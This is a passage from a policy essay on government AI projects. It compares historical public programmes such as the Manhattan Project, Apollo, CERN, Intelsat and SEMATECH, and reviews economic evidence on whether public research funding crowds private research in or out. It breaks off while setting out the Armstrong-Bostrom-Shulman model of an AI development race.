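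A lagging model is much less useful for military advantage or for discovering what the newest systems can do. If a new ability first appears in a closed model, a government that can test only open-weight models may learn about it four to eight months late. This delay matters most for cyberattacks. Criminals can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears at the frontier. Defenders need early access to the leading companies' models to use that time. A government can get this access by contract or by law for far less than it would cost to train a rival model.

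## What earlier public programmes show

Proposals for public AI projects rely heavily on comparisons with earlier programmes. Belfield cites CERN and the F-35, MacAskill draws on Intelsat, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants something like the Manhattan Project. These programmes had little in common apart from their size. To judge how relevant each is to AI, it helps to ask whether private investors would have paid for it, whether it had a goal that anyone could check, who did the work, and whether it succeeded.

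### Crash programmes with one customer

The US government started the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. No private investor would have paid for it, because the government was the only possible customer. Companies still did most of the building. Many joined "kicking and screaming" because they already had plenty of other war work, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014).

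General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to make the plutonium. Its engineers reviewed the research and told him that regular production by 1945 was unlikely even on favourable assumptions. The company took the job anyway, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers didn't want to profit from another war. The government would own any patents and cover any losses. DuPont insisted on complete control of design, construction and operation, and the university scientists had to accept a subordinate role. The company built the reactors at Hanford, Washington, where the construction camp could hold 51,000 people. After the war it asked to leave, and the secretary of war couldn't persuade it to stay.

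Groves spent heavily to finish the Manhattan Project quickly. He built factories for several unproven processes at once, fixed their designs before scientists had finished the research, and skipped the pilot plants that normally come first. This led to intermittent shutdowns and constant repairs, according to the Department of Energy (2010), but the project tested a bomb in July 1945, little more than two and a half years after President Roosevelt's final approval. It cost $2.2 billion. The first estimate, which covered a shorter period, was $148 million, according to Stine (2009) in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it.

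A government AI project could, like Groves, fund several teams with different methods, but it could hardly match his secrecy. Data centres that draw gigawatts are easy to see, and legislators would know they were voting for hundreds of billions of dollars.

Apollo's goal was just as easy to check. In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the moon and bring him back safely before the end of the decade. Again there was no private market, and companies did most of the work. NASA spent 90–95% of its Apollo money outside government, according to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*. Contractor employees on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. By the mid-1960s there were about ten contractor employees for each NASA employee.

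NASA needed those civil servants to check its contractors' work. It kept its own laboratories strong, hired some companies to watch others, and sent consultants to look for problems. Even so, when a NASA manager wrote a report in 1965 sharply criticising North American, which was building the spacecraft, his criticism was softened as it passed up the hierarchy. NASA's head, James Webb, still didn't know about the report when a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967. NASA's investigators blamed poor engineering and carelessness at both NASA and North American. Webb then replaced several managers, made North American do the same, and brought in Boeing to supervise how the parts fitted together.

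Belfield ranks private AI projects last on safety because competition pushes companies to hurry. Public ownership may remove the pressure to earn money, but a president's promise can also rush a project. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress and the press asked whether Kennedy's deadline had pushed NASA into taking shortcuts.

Webb was better at managing money and votes. NASA first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion, and Webb padded later estimates so that the programme could survive if Congress gave it less than he asked for. The final cost was fairly close to the first estimate, at $19.4 billion or $25.4 billion depending on which activities are counted. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the cost at $288 billion in 2019 dollars when the robotic missions and the earlier Gemini flights are included. Webb also put the new centre for crewed spacecraft near Houston, the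 home of the congressman whose subcommittee controlled NASA's budget. Nighohossian sees this kind of politics as a reason to keep the government out of AI, but it was part of how Webb ran Apollo.

Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. Energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, yet people generally consider it less successful. Instead of a single goal, officials wanted a variety of energy sources, technologies cheap enough to sell, and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, while new energy technology had to attract millions of private buyers. A 2010 paper in *Research Policy*, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn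 From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, makes the same point about the single customer.

Frontier AI looks more like energy than like the moon landing. Most of its customers are private, and people disagree about what would count as AGI, so the people running a programme to build it might never know that they had finished. A narrower public project could have a clear goal, such as testing every new frontier model before its release, and a legislature could check whether that goal was met.

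### Shared scientific machines

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the rising cost of accelerators. Private capital wasn't an option because nobody could sell the discovery of a particle. Member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN's staff design the accelerators, companies supply the parts, and thousands of university researchers run the experiments.

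CERN has delivered one large machine after another, though not always on time. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and expected it to start in 2005. It started in September 2008, broke down nine days later, and didn't run again for over a year. In 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, the particle it was mainly built to look for. CERN's most valuable product for the economy was the World Wide Web, which nobody had asked it to make. Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web there in 1989, CERN gave the software away in 1993, and companies elsewhere built businesses on it.

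The United States tried to build a larger collider by itself. The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN also had overruns and reluctant members, but its members fund it under a treaty, so one country can't stop the work alone. An AI project that needed new money every few years would benefit from the same protection.

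However, CERN's machines last much longer than AI chips. The Large Hadron Collider sits in a tunnel that CERN dug for its previous large machine, and an accelerator from 1959 still feeds particles into it. Members of a "CERN for AI" would have to replace most of their equipment within about six years.

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how far a shared project can overrun its budget and schedule. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it. They had a clear goal, which was to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. At that time they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the reactor in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and under the schedule that the ITER Organization proposed in 2024, research will begin in 2034.

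Much of ITER's trouble comes from how its members divided the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a reactor, so they mostly contribute parts instead of cash. South Korea makes four of the nine sections of the reactor's vessel, and Europe makes the other five. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some sections were too uneven to weld properly and that cooling pipes had cracked. Both problems needed long repairs. The pandemic also caused delays, as did the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind.

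An AI cluster would be easier to share than a fusion project, because the members could buy finished chips from one supplier. The risk of delay would return if every member demanded a data centre or a manufacturing contract at home. An 18-year delay, which fusion research can withstand, would make an AI cluster useless.

Private investors have also become more interested in fusion since the members signed the ITER agreement, when very few companies were trying to build reactors. By mid-2025 fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion. Several hope to produce electricity before ITER runs at full power, but none has produced any yet.

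### Ventures between states and companies

Intelsat's history began in 1960, when AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the government didn't leave the system to AT&T. Most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve poorer countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. AT&T was also working on satellites that move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. Satellites that stay above one spot on Earth would suit the armed forces and poorer countries better.

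In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half of it and the general public owned the other half, while the president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT's first share sale raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than it was selling. The company managed Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, for the member countries and hired other companies to build the satellites.

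A country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system. The United States started with about 60%, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5% as new members joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, an extra 8.5% was enough for certain decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

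Intelsat moved quickly because the governments left the hardest questions for later. They signed a temporary agreement in 1964, launched the first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The United States gave up influence in exchange for this speed. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, it could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT had to stop managing the system. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took many of Intelsat's customers, and its members privatised it in 2001. It went bankrupt with heavy debts in 2020, and its competitor SES bought it in 2025.

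Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multinational AGI project. Intelsat does prove that governments can share control of a valuable commercial technology and still build it fast. But the American government no longer has the advantage it had in 1962, when it controlled all the country's rockets and AT&T couldn't launch anything without its help. Companies own almost all AI chips and can use them without asking the government. America's allies also have more to bargain with than they did then, because the chip supply chain depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. That gives the American government a stronger reason to share control, but it could also slow negotiations.

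Private investors wanted public money before they would commit much of their own to the first railway across the United States, because the line would cross long stretches of country with few customers. In 1862 Congress chose two companies, Union Pacific and Central Pacific, to build towards each other. It gave them alternate square miles of land beside the track and lent them $16,000 to $48,000 per mile, depending on the terrain, for 30 years. Brookings points out that the land became more valuable once trains arrived, so the companies made their subsidy more valuable by building the line. They also borrowed from private lenders against the same assets, and in 1864 Congress agreed to let them repay those lenders before the government.

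The companies joined their tracks in Utah in 1869, seven years before the legal deadline. But some of Union Pacific's leading shareholders had cheated the company. They controlled a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and hired it to build the line at inflated prices. If a mile of track cost $50,000 to build and Crédit Mobilier charged $80,000, for example, the insiders would keep $30,000 and the railway would be left with the debt. One of them, the congressman Oakes Ames, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress, and a newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872.

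Union Pacific went bankrupt in 1893, although the government eventually recovered its loans. Congress had secured low rates for government freight, but not for farmers in towns with a single line, who sometimes paid twice as much to ship the same weight a short distance as it cost to ship it farther on a route with competition. Congress began to regulate rates in 1887, 25 years after it approved the subsidy.

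Governments that subsidise data centres could repeat these mistakes. If a builder's managers also control one of its suppliers, they can inflate the cost of a publicly guaranteed project. Paying builders by the mile also rewarded long routes, and paying them by the chip or megawatt would reward large sites, whether or not anyone used them.

The F-35 fighter is a different kind of venture, because companies would never have built it without a government order. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin as the main contractor in 2001 and expected to develop and buy 2,866 aircraft for $233 billion, or about $81 million each. By 2012 it expected to pay $396 billion for 2,457, or about $161 million each. Belfield gives roughly this total, $400 billion, as the programme's initial research and development cost, but development accounted for only about $55 billion of it. Most of the rest was for buying the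 aircraft.

The programme overran partly because the Pentagon wanted a single basic design for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps, whose version had to land vertically. The Pentagon also started production long before it finished testing, so mechanics had to fix aircraft that had already left the factory. The first squadron was ready in 2015, about five years late. The programme has still delivered more than 1,200 aircraft, and many allied air forces have chosen to buy them.

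Belfield admires the F-35 programme's three tiers of partners, but sharing the cost saved the United States fairly little. Britain, the only partner in the top tier, contributed about $2 billion to development but didn't get full access to the technology. In 2009 an American programme official said no partner would receive the source code of the aircraft's software. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish companies made hundreds of the aircraft's parts.

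Belfield's AI partnership would rely on the allies' freedom to leave, but the F-35 programme suggests that the leading country may be just as willing to expel a partner. Allies that want to keep access to a model would need more than a place in the programme, such as their own copy of the model's weights or data centres on their own soil.

### Public programmes in computing

ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was small and cheap. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, wanted to connect the computers of the researchers it funded, and hired a Massachusetts company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, to build the equipment. The first message travelled between two Californian laboratories in October 1969. Private companies showed little interest, and AT&T turned the network down when ARPA offered it in the early 1970s. ARPA had no single goal for the network beyond making the connections work, and email,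 which soon became the main use, was an afterthought.

In the mid-1980s, the National Science Foundation (NSF) connected five new supercomputer centres so that academics across the country could use them. Its network, NSFNET, grew quickly. In 1987 the NSF chose a group of Michigan universities to run the network's main lines with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The NSF spent about $58 million on these lines over eight years, and its partners contributed a great deal of equipment and capacity.

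NSFNET's rules limited it to research and education, so a few start-ups began selling network access to companies. In 1990 the operators of NSFNET set up an organisation that soon sold commercial access over the same lines as the public traffic. Its competitors complained that the NSF had given it an unfair advantage. The NSF then planned a fuller handover to commercial networks. It funded exchange points where any commercial network could connect with the others, and gave regional university networks temporary subsidies to buy service from companies. It switched off the NSFNET backbone in April 1995.

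The NSF's withdrawal from its network is probably the best example of a government leaving a market well. It stopped owning the network but kept paying for researchers to use one, much as a government might replace its own AI machines with vouchers. It also made sure that no single company controlled the connections. The precedent doesn't fit frontier AI well, though, because the government built the network before the market developed.

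Through SEMATECH, the US government entered a market that already existed. By 1986 Japanese companies were selling more computer chips than American companies. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH as a research consortium, and the Defense Department agreed to match their contributions with about $100 million a year. The companies had money of their own, but they all depended on the same struggling equipment makers, and none wanted to pay for improvements that would help its competitors just as much.

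The consortium first planned to develop new manufacturing methods together, but its members didn't want to share their best methods, so it concentrated on the equipment makers instead. In 1993 it reached its main technical goal of making circuits with details 0.35 micrometres wide using only American equipment. One of its expensive failures was GCA, which made the machines that print circuits on chips. The consortium put tens of millions of dollars into GCA, but too few chipmakers bought the machines and the company closed the same year.

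American companies regained the lead in chip sales at about the same time, and SEMATECH's supporters gave it much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because the United States had also made Japan sign a trade agreement on chips, Japan's economy had slumped, and Intel was selling enormous numbers of processors for personal computers. In 1994 the members decided they could manage without federal money, and the subsidy ended two years later. For AI, the consortium is a better model for shared work on security or safety testing than for a joint frontier model, because developers would guard their training methods as closely as the chipmakers guarded their own methods.

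Japan's Fifth Generation project was a public attempt to lead the world in AI. In 1982 the trade ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo and asked the country's largest electronics companies to lend it researchers. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, over ten years. It wanted to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge, hold conversations and translate languages.

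The project relied on one method, logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute designed special machines to do this with many processors at once. The machines worked, and the largest had hundreds of processors. But American companies were selling general-purpose processors by the million and making them faster every year, so an ordinary workstation could soon do much the same work for less. Hardly anyone wanted the special machines. The project never got close to fluent conversation or translation, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

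The Japanese programme trained a generation of computer scientists, but it is an uncomfortable precedent for *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which proposes catching up by betting on research where scale matters less. Such a bet can succeed, but Groves pursued several approaches at once in case some failed. The Japanese ministry chose only one, in a field where private companies were improving the alternative every year.

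### When states led and when they withdrew

| Programme | Would private investors have paid at the start? | One measurable goal? | What the state did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | Yes | Kept control of nuclear weapons |
| Apollo | No | Yes | Stopped in 1972 |
| CERN | No | One for each machine | Still pays |
| ITER | Hardly any | Yes | Still pays |
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes, global coverage | Privatised it in 2001 |
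| Transcontinental railway | Only with subsidies | Yes | Regulated rates from 1887 |
| F-35 | No | No, three versions | Still the main customer |
| ARPANET and NSFNET | Hardly any | No | Left it to companies in 1995 |
| SEMATECH | Yes, but not for shared suppliers | Yes | Stopped paying in 1996 |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, for other kinds of computer | No, several broad aims | Stopped in 1992 |

In most of these cases, governments led where no private market existed yet. When a market developed, they usually shared the field with companies or left it. They stayed where they remained the only serious customer, as with weapons and particle physics.

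Some of the withdrawals may have had more to do with the politics of the time than with any general rule. NSFNET, SEMATECH and Intelsat all lost their public role between 1995 and 2001, after the Cold War, when many governments were selling public companies. A government with different politics might have stayed involved.

Intelsat and SEMATECH also show that governments sometimes enter a field that private companies already occupy or want to enter. The government wanted satellite coverage for poor countries from Intelsat and secure American suppliers from SEMATECH, and the market wasn't providing either. Supporters of public compute likewise want research and independent testing that companies have little reason to pay for.

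Airbus, which Belfield mentions briefly, is the hardest case to reconcile with the general rule. France and West Germany founded it in 1970 to build airliners, when American companies dominated the market. Governments lent it money for each new model, and it had to repay them mainly from sales, so the governments shared the risk of failure. It sold very few aircraft for most of its first decade. In 2003 it delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

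Airbus shows that state-backed companies can catch up with private leaders in an industry that needs enormous capital, but it took more than thirty years. A good airliner design sells for decades, so the products Airbus had to match changed slowly. If the leading AI machine keeps improving by a factor of 2.7 each year, a public developer won't have that long to catch up.

### The failures people forget

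People remember the moon landing better than they remember failed programmes, so a list of famous precedents makes governments look more capable than they are. Suppose governments start 20 large programmes and five succeed. If people remember four of the successes and two of the failures, the success rate will seem to be 67% rather than 25%.

A fairer test is to compare successful programmes with failed ones that began with similar hopes, such as CERN with the Texas collider and Airbus with Concorde. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in 1962 and expected to spend less than £200 million. They spent more than £1 billion, and only 14 entered regular service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. Some of the same governments and companies took part in both Concorde and Airbus, and the main difference is that Airbus built planes that other airlines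 wanted to buy.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is worth considering alongside Apollo. Congress created it in 1980 to support plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale, because companies considered them too risky. It had plenty of money and a measurable target, the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. It fell far short and closed in 1986. Stine gives several reasons, including environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a hostile new president. But energy prices had also fallen, which greatly reduced the need for its product. A public AI project faces the same danger, because the price of any given level of AI ability falls so quickly.

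Clear goals and generous budgets are not enough, since ITER, the Texas collider and the synthetic fuel programme started with both. Apollo and the Manhattan Project also had a customer who was certain to use the result, and they finished before political support ran out.

A fair comparison also has to count private companies' forgotten failures. Iridium, a satellite telephone network led by Motorola, cost about $5 billion and went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after it opened. New investors bought it for $25 million, and a Pentagon contract helped keep it operating. Nobody has a complete list of large public and private projects in comparable fields, so we can't tell from these cases which kind fails more often, and they are more useful for seeing how projects fail.

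### What is different about AI

AI companies today resemble past contractors in several ways. It was already normal for the government to depend on private skill. DuPont had the engineers Groves needed, and AT&T had some of the best satellite researchers in the world.

But DuPont had no other customers for plutonium. AI developers and cloud companies have the staff and machines, but they also have paying customers for almost everything they can supply. A government that wanted to borrow a gigawatt of their capacity would have to compete with those customers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a full 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a gigawatt would earn up to $24 billion a year, nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates such a site costs per year. No company would give up that revenue for a one-dollar fee like DuPont's, and a government would find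 it hard to force one to in peacetime.

The government also has less to offer AI companies than it offered firms in earlier programmes. It supplied rockets for AT&T and land for the railways, and it was the only customer for North American's moon ship. Leading AI companies can raise their own capital and find their own buyers. They still need permits, electricity and export licences, so governments can bargain for some computing time or early access to models, but this doesn't give them the kind of control that Groves had over the Manhattan Project.

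## Whether public research money adds to private research or replaces it

When a government pays for research, companies may respond by spending more of their own money on the same kind of research, which economists call crowding in, or less, which they call crowding out. Histories of programmes such as SEMATECH can't show which happened, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent without the public money. Economists have tried to measure the effect in defence, medicine, energy and space.

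### Why the effect can go either way

Crowding out happens when both sides bid for something in fixed supply. Suppose 1,000 people have a rare research skill, and companies employ all of them at $300,000 a year, or $300 million in total. The government then offers $30 million a year to hire some of them. If nobody else can learn the skill quickly and the companies keep their budgets the same, average pay rises to:

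($300 million + $30 million) ÷ 1,000 = $330,000

The companies can now afford only 909 of the 1,000 researchers, and the government hires the other 91. The country pays 10% more for the same amount of research, and companies do 9% less of it. But company spending hasn't changed, so a study that measured only spending would find no crowding out. The same can happen with chips when factories are at full capacity.

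Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, describe three ways in which public money could increase private research rather than replace it. A company that builds a laboratory for a government contract may also use it for its own projects, making them cheap enough to be worth doing. Knowledge and trained people can spread to other companies in the industry. Public money can also fund good projects at firms that can't get loans.

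### Evidence from scientists' pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) provides the best-known evidence of crowding out. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training scientists takes years, so some extra funding can go to higher pay instead of more research. Using US survey data on pay, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending adds may be 30–50% too high. If so, where the usual estimate is $100 million of extra research, the true figure would be about $67–77 million.

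The journalist Virginia Postrel (1999) reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the defence programmes needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This contrast is good evidence that government spending caused the rises, because a general boom would have helped both groups. It isn't conclusive, because a government that funds more aircraft research often buys more aircraft too, and manufacturers need engineers to build them.

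Moretti and his co-authors found signs that the supply of researchers is more flexible. Across rich countries, research employment grew much more than research pay when public funding increased. But this is mostly a correlation. Their stricter test confirmed it only in French industry data and was otherwise too imprecise. They also suggest that the extra researchers may have come from other industries or countries, so an increase in one country could mean fewer researchers in another.

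### Defence budgets and private research

A simple comparison of public and private research spending can mislead, because governments may support industries that are already struggling or thriving. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which mostly have political causes. The American budget grew under Ronald Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after the attacks of September 2001. Such changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. They predicted how much each change would affect each industry, then used those predictions to separate the effect of public money from the effect of how well the industry was already doing. Their main sample covers 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009.

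When public funding for research inside companies rose by 10%, the companies' own research spending rose by about 5% the next year. The margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 9%. To convert this into dollars, you need to know how much the companies already spend:

extra private dollars per public dollar ≈ 0.518 × private research ÷ public research

In the average industry in the sample, companies spent nearly 12 times as much of their own money on research as the government gave them, so each public dollar led to about $6 of additional private research. In American aerospace, where private research was $5.3 billion and public funding was $4.3 billion in 2002, each public dollar led to only 64 cents of additional private research.

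A second sample covered about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, and each firm was compared with itself before and after it received public money. A euro of subsidy led to roughly 85 cents of extra private research spending, though this estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect across whole industries is larger, possibly because knowledge spreads between firms.

Companies might also have done more research because they expected larger military orders. To check this, the economists looked at military wages and at purchases other than research, and found that neither was related to private research. Their results cover only research inside companies, so they don't measure the effect of grants to universities or government laboratories.

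Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, instead studied the whole American economy. They used budget documents, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress made 257 large changes to research funding at five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 changes made for short-term economic reasons, such as stimulus during a recession. Most of the others had a specific purpose, such as putting a man on the moon, and had little to do with the state of the economy. They then measured what happened over the 15 years after the remaining changes, allowing for trends that had begun earlier.

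| Public money for | Extra private research per public dollar or euro | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside companies, average of 26 countries | $6 | Moretti and colleagues |
| Defence research in US aerospace, 2002 | $0.64 | Moretti and colleagues |
| Research inside French firms | €0.85 | Moretti and colleagues |
| US civilian research | Up to $0.20 | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| US defence research | Up to $0.85 after five years, later as low as −$0.88 | Fieldhouse and Mertens |

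The first three estimates are for yearly spending and the last two are for the accumulated value of past research, so they aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons between industries can also make a transfer look like growth when a defence programme draws engineers from car makers to aircraft makers, whereas national totals include the car makers' loss. The $6 figure also depends on applying one percentage to industries where public money is a tiny share of the total. The lower estimates are a safer guide to a large national programme, and they suggest that public money usually adds to private research, but often by less than a dollar for each dollar spent.

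Fieldhouse and Mertens found larger effects on productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. When civilian funding raised the government's total stock of research by 1%, productivity was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. They estimate a return of 140–210%. The funding may have helped partly by training people, since the number of new science and engineering PhDs rose by more than 1% after about ten years. They found no lasting productivity gain from defence research, perhaps because secrecy keeps other companies from using it.

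### Grants for medical research and small firms

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Each of its expert panels reviews applications on related science, and an application's chance of success depends partly on its rank within its panel. One of two equally good applications can therefore fail because its panel had stronger competition that year. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used this element of luck to compare research areas that received more money with those that received less.

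*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting: Evidence from NIH Funding Rules* (2019) found that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by private companies. An early NBER summary, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gave 3.1. Depending on the version, one extra patent cost the public about $3–4 million. This is good evidence that companies build on public science, at least in medicine, where published biology can lead directly to a drug. But patents vary enormously in value, and their number doesn't measure how much the companies spent.

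Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied small firms that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants and funded those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below it were probably very similar, so later differences between them are likely due to the grant. In her 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell found that an early-stage grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grant also led to more patents and revenue, and its effects were stronger for firms that were short of money.

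The larger grants for later stages did much less. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that they had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of the early winners never applied for a later-stage grant, and she saw signs that the firms that did apply were the weaker ones.

Howell doubts that investors simply treat a grant as a sign of quality. A study of European grants by Santoleri and colleagues also found that firms that received only an official "quality stamp", without money, didn't improve.

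Howell's results show what happened to the winners, but not whether total private investment rose, because some of the venture capital the winners attracted might otherwise have gone to firms that lost. Cohen (2026), however, argues that the department's grants can also stimulate research at other firms in related fields.

### Two answers about the space programme

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) measured how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing. To estimate where space money would have gone if politicians hadn't been trying to help particular places, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties already specialised in relevant technology before the space race (American Economic Association, *Research Highlights Podcast*). They then followed those places from 1947 to 1992.

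Output, employment and investment grew in the space-related industries, but the wider economic effects were modest. The study found few signs that the technology spread more broadly, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

Fieldhouse and Mertens came to a more favourable conclusion. When they looked only at changes in NASA's budget, national productivity rose about as much as it did for civilian research in general, though after a longer delay. Both results could be right. If space research helped every county about equally, a comparison between counties wouldn't detect the benefit, while a study of the whole economy would. But in a national study, improvements that happened at the same time for other reasons can be mistaken for effects of NASA's spending. Neither result supports a promise that a "moonshot" for AI would quickly pay for itself.

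### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covers AI. Evaluators could help fill this gap by using Howell's method to compare users of Britain's AI Research Resource with rejected applicants.

Applying the estimates directly to AI would be a mistake, and the mechanisms behind them are a better guide. If a government gave AI companies $1 billion a year for research and they spent $100 billion of their own, the formula from Moretti's study would imply that each extra public dollar adds about $52 of private research, which is hard to believe.

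Chips are scarce in the short run, but most public purchases are too small to have much effect on the market. Solstice, the largest of the new American laboratory machines, will have computing power equal to about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A government would have needed about 9% of that stock to match OpenAI at the time. If chipmakers couldn't expand production right away, a purchase of that size would leave fewer chips for everyone else until they did. Start-ups and universities, which public compute is meant to help, would probably be the ones to go without, because hyperscalers can pay more and order further ahead.

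Experienced frontier researchers are also scarce. If a public laboratory recruited hundreds of them from companies, much of its budget would go into higher pay, much as in the example of the 1,000 specialists. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argues that subsidies for hiring scientists accomplish little if universities don't train more of them. Paying for PhD students takes longer but gives companies and the state more people to hire.

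Funding to train researchers also has to be steady. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let growth slow sharply. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* finds that this caused serious problems in the job market for researchers.

Who receives the money also matters. The grants Howell studied worked best for firms that lacked money, whereas a company like Meta, which plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, can raise its own. If the government paid such a company for research it was going to do anyway, public money would mostly replace private money. University laboratories are short of compute, and many start-ups are short of cash, so grants to them are more likely to produce additional research. When grant recipients publish their methods, as the developers of Apertus and Olmo did, companies can build on that work without competing for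 the same staff.

### Paying for speed or for safety

If public money increases private research, it may also make AI advance faster. How soon this happens depends on where the money goes. In Moretti's data, companies increased their own research within a year of receiving public money, while Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity gains from civilian research took 8–15 years to become clear. A government contract with a leading developer could therefore affect the current race, while a grant for basic university research probably wouldn't for many years.

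Public research in one country may also increase private research in others. Moretti and his co-authors found that when public research in an industry rose by 10% in comparable countries, private research at home usually rose by 1.5% to 9%, depending on how they defined "comparable". This may be because knowledge crosses borders, or because companies work harder to keep up with foreign rivals. The evidence is weaker than for the domestic effect, because the economists assumed that foreign governments' decisions were unrelated to conditions at home. China wasn't in the sample, so the estimates don't measure how Chinese companies would respond to an American programme.

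Governments can reduce the risk that public money replaces private research by funding safety research, which companies tend to underfund, instead of capabilities research. Safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems and ways to prevent it, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems able to do more. The two kinds of research sometimes overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and also easier to sell.

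Public funding for safety research can also crowd out private research. Suppose a government hires 100 safety researchers and companies don't replace the ones they lose. If 60 come from companies' capabilities teams, 30 from their safety teams and 10 from outside the field, there are 70 more people working on safety and 60 fewer on capabilities. If 90 come from the safety teams and 10 from outside, there are only 10 more people working on safety, and the capabilities teams stay the same size. In the second case, the public might gain researchers who are free to publish bad news, but the companies would have fewer people checking new models before release. A government could avoid much of this by training new safety researchers and giving existing university scientists compute and access to models, although the training would take years.

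## How public spending could slow or speed a race

AI developers are in a race when finishing first is very valuable and they can finish sooner by taking less care. Public money could add a competitor, remove several, or change how far apart the competitors are. A simple model helps separate these effects.

### A race in which care costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

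| Outcome | What the team gets |
|---|---|
| It builds a safe AI | 1 |
| Another team builds a safe AI | 1 − e |
| Any team's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The variable e measures enmity between teams, from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The variable µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

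Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning gives it s on average and losing gives it s × (1 − e), so winning is worth s × e more. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its safety level, so the gain and the loss are equal:

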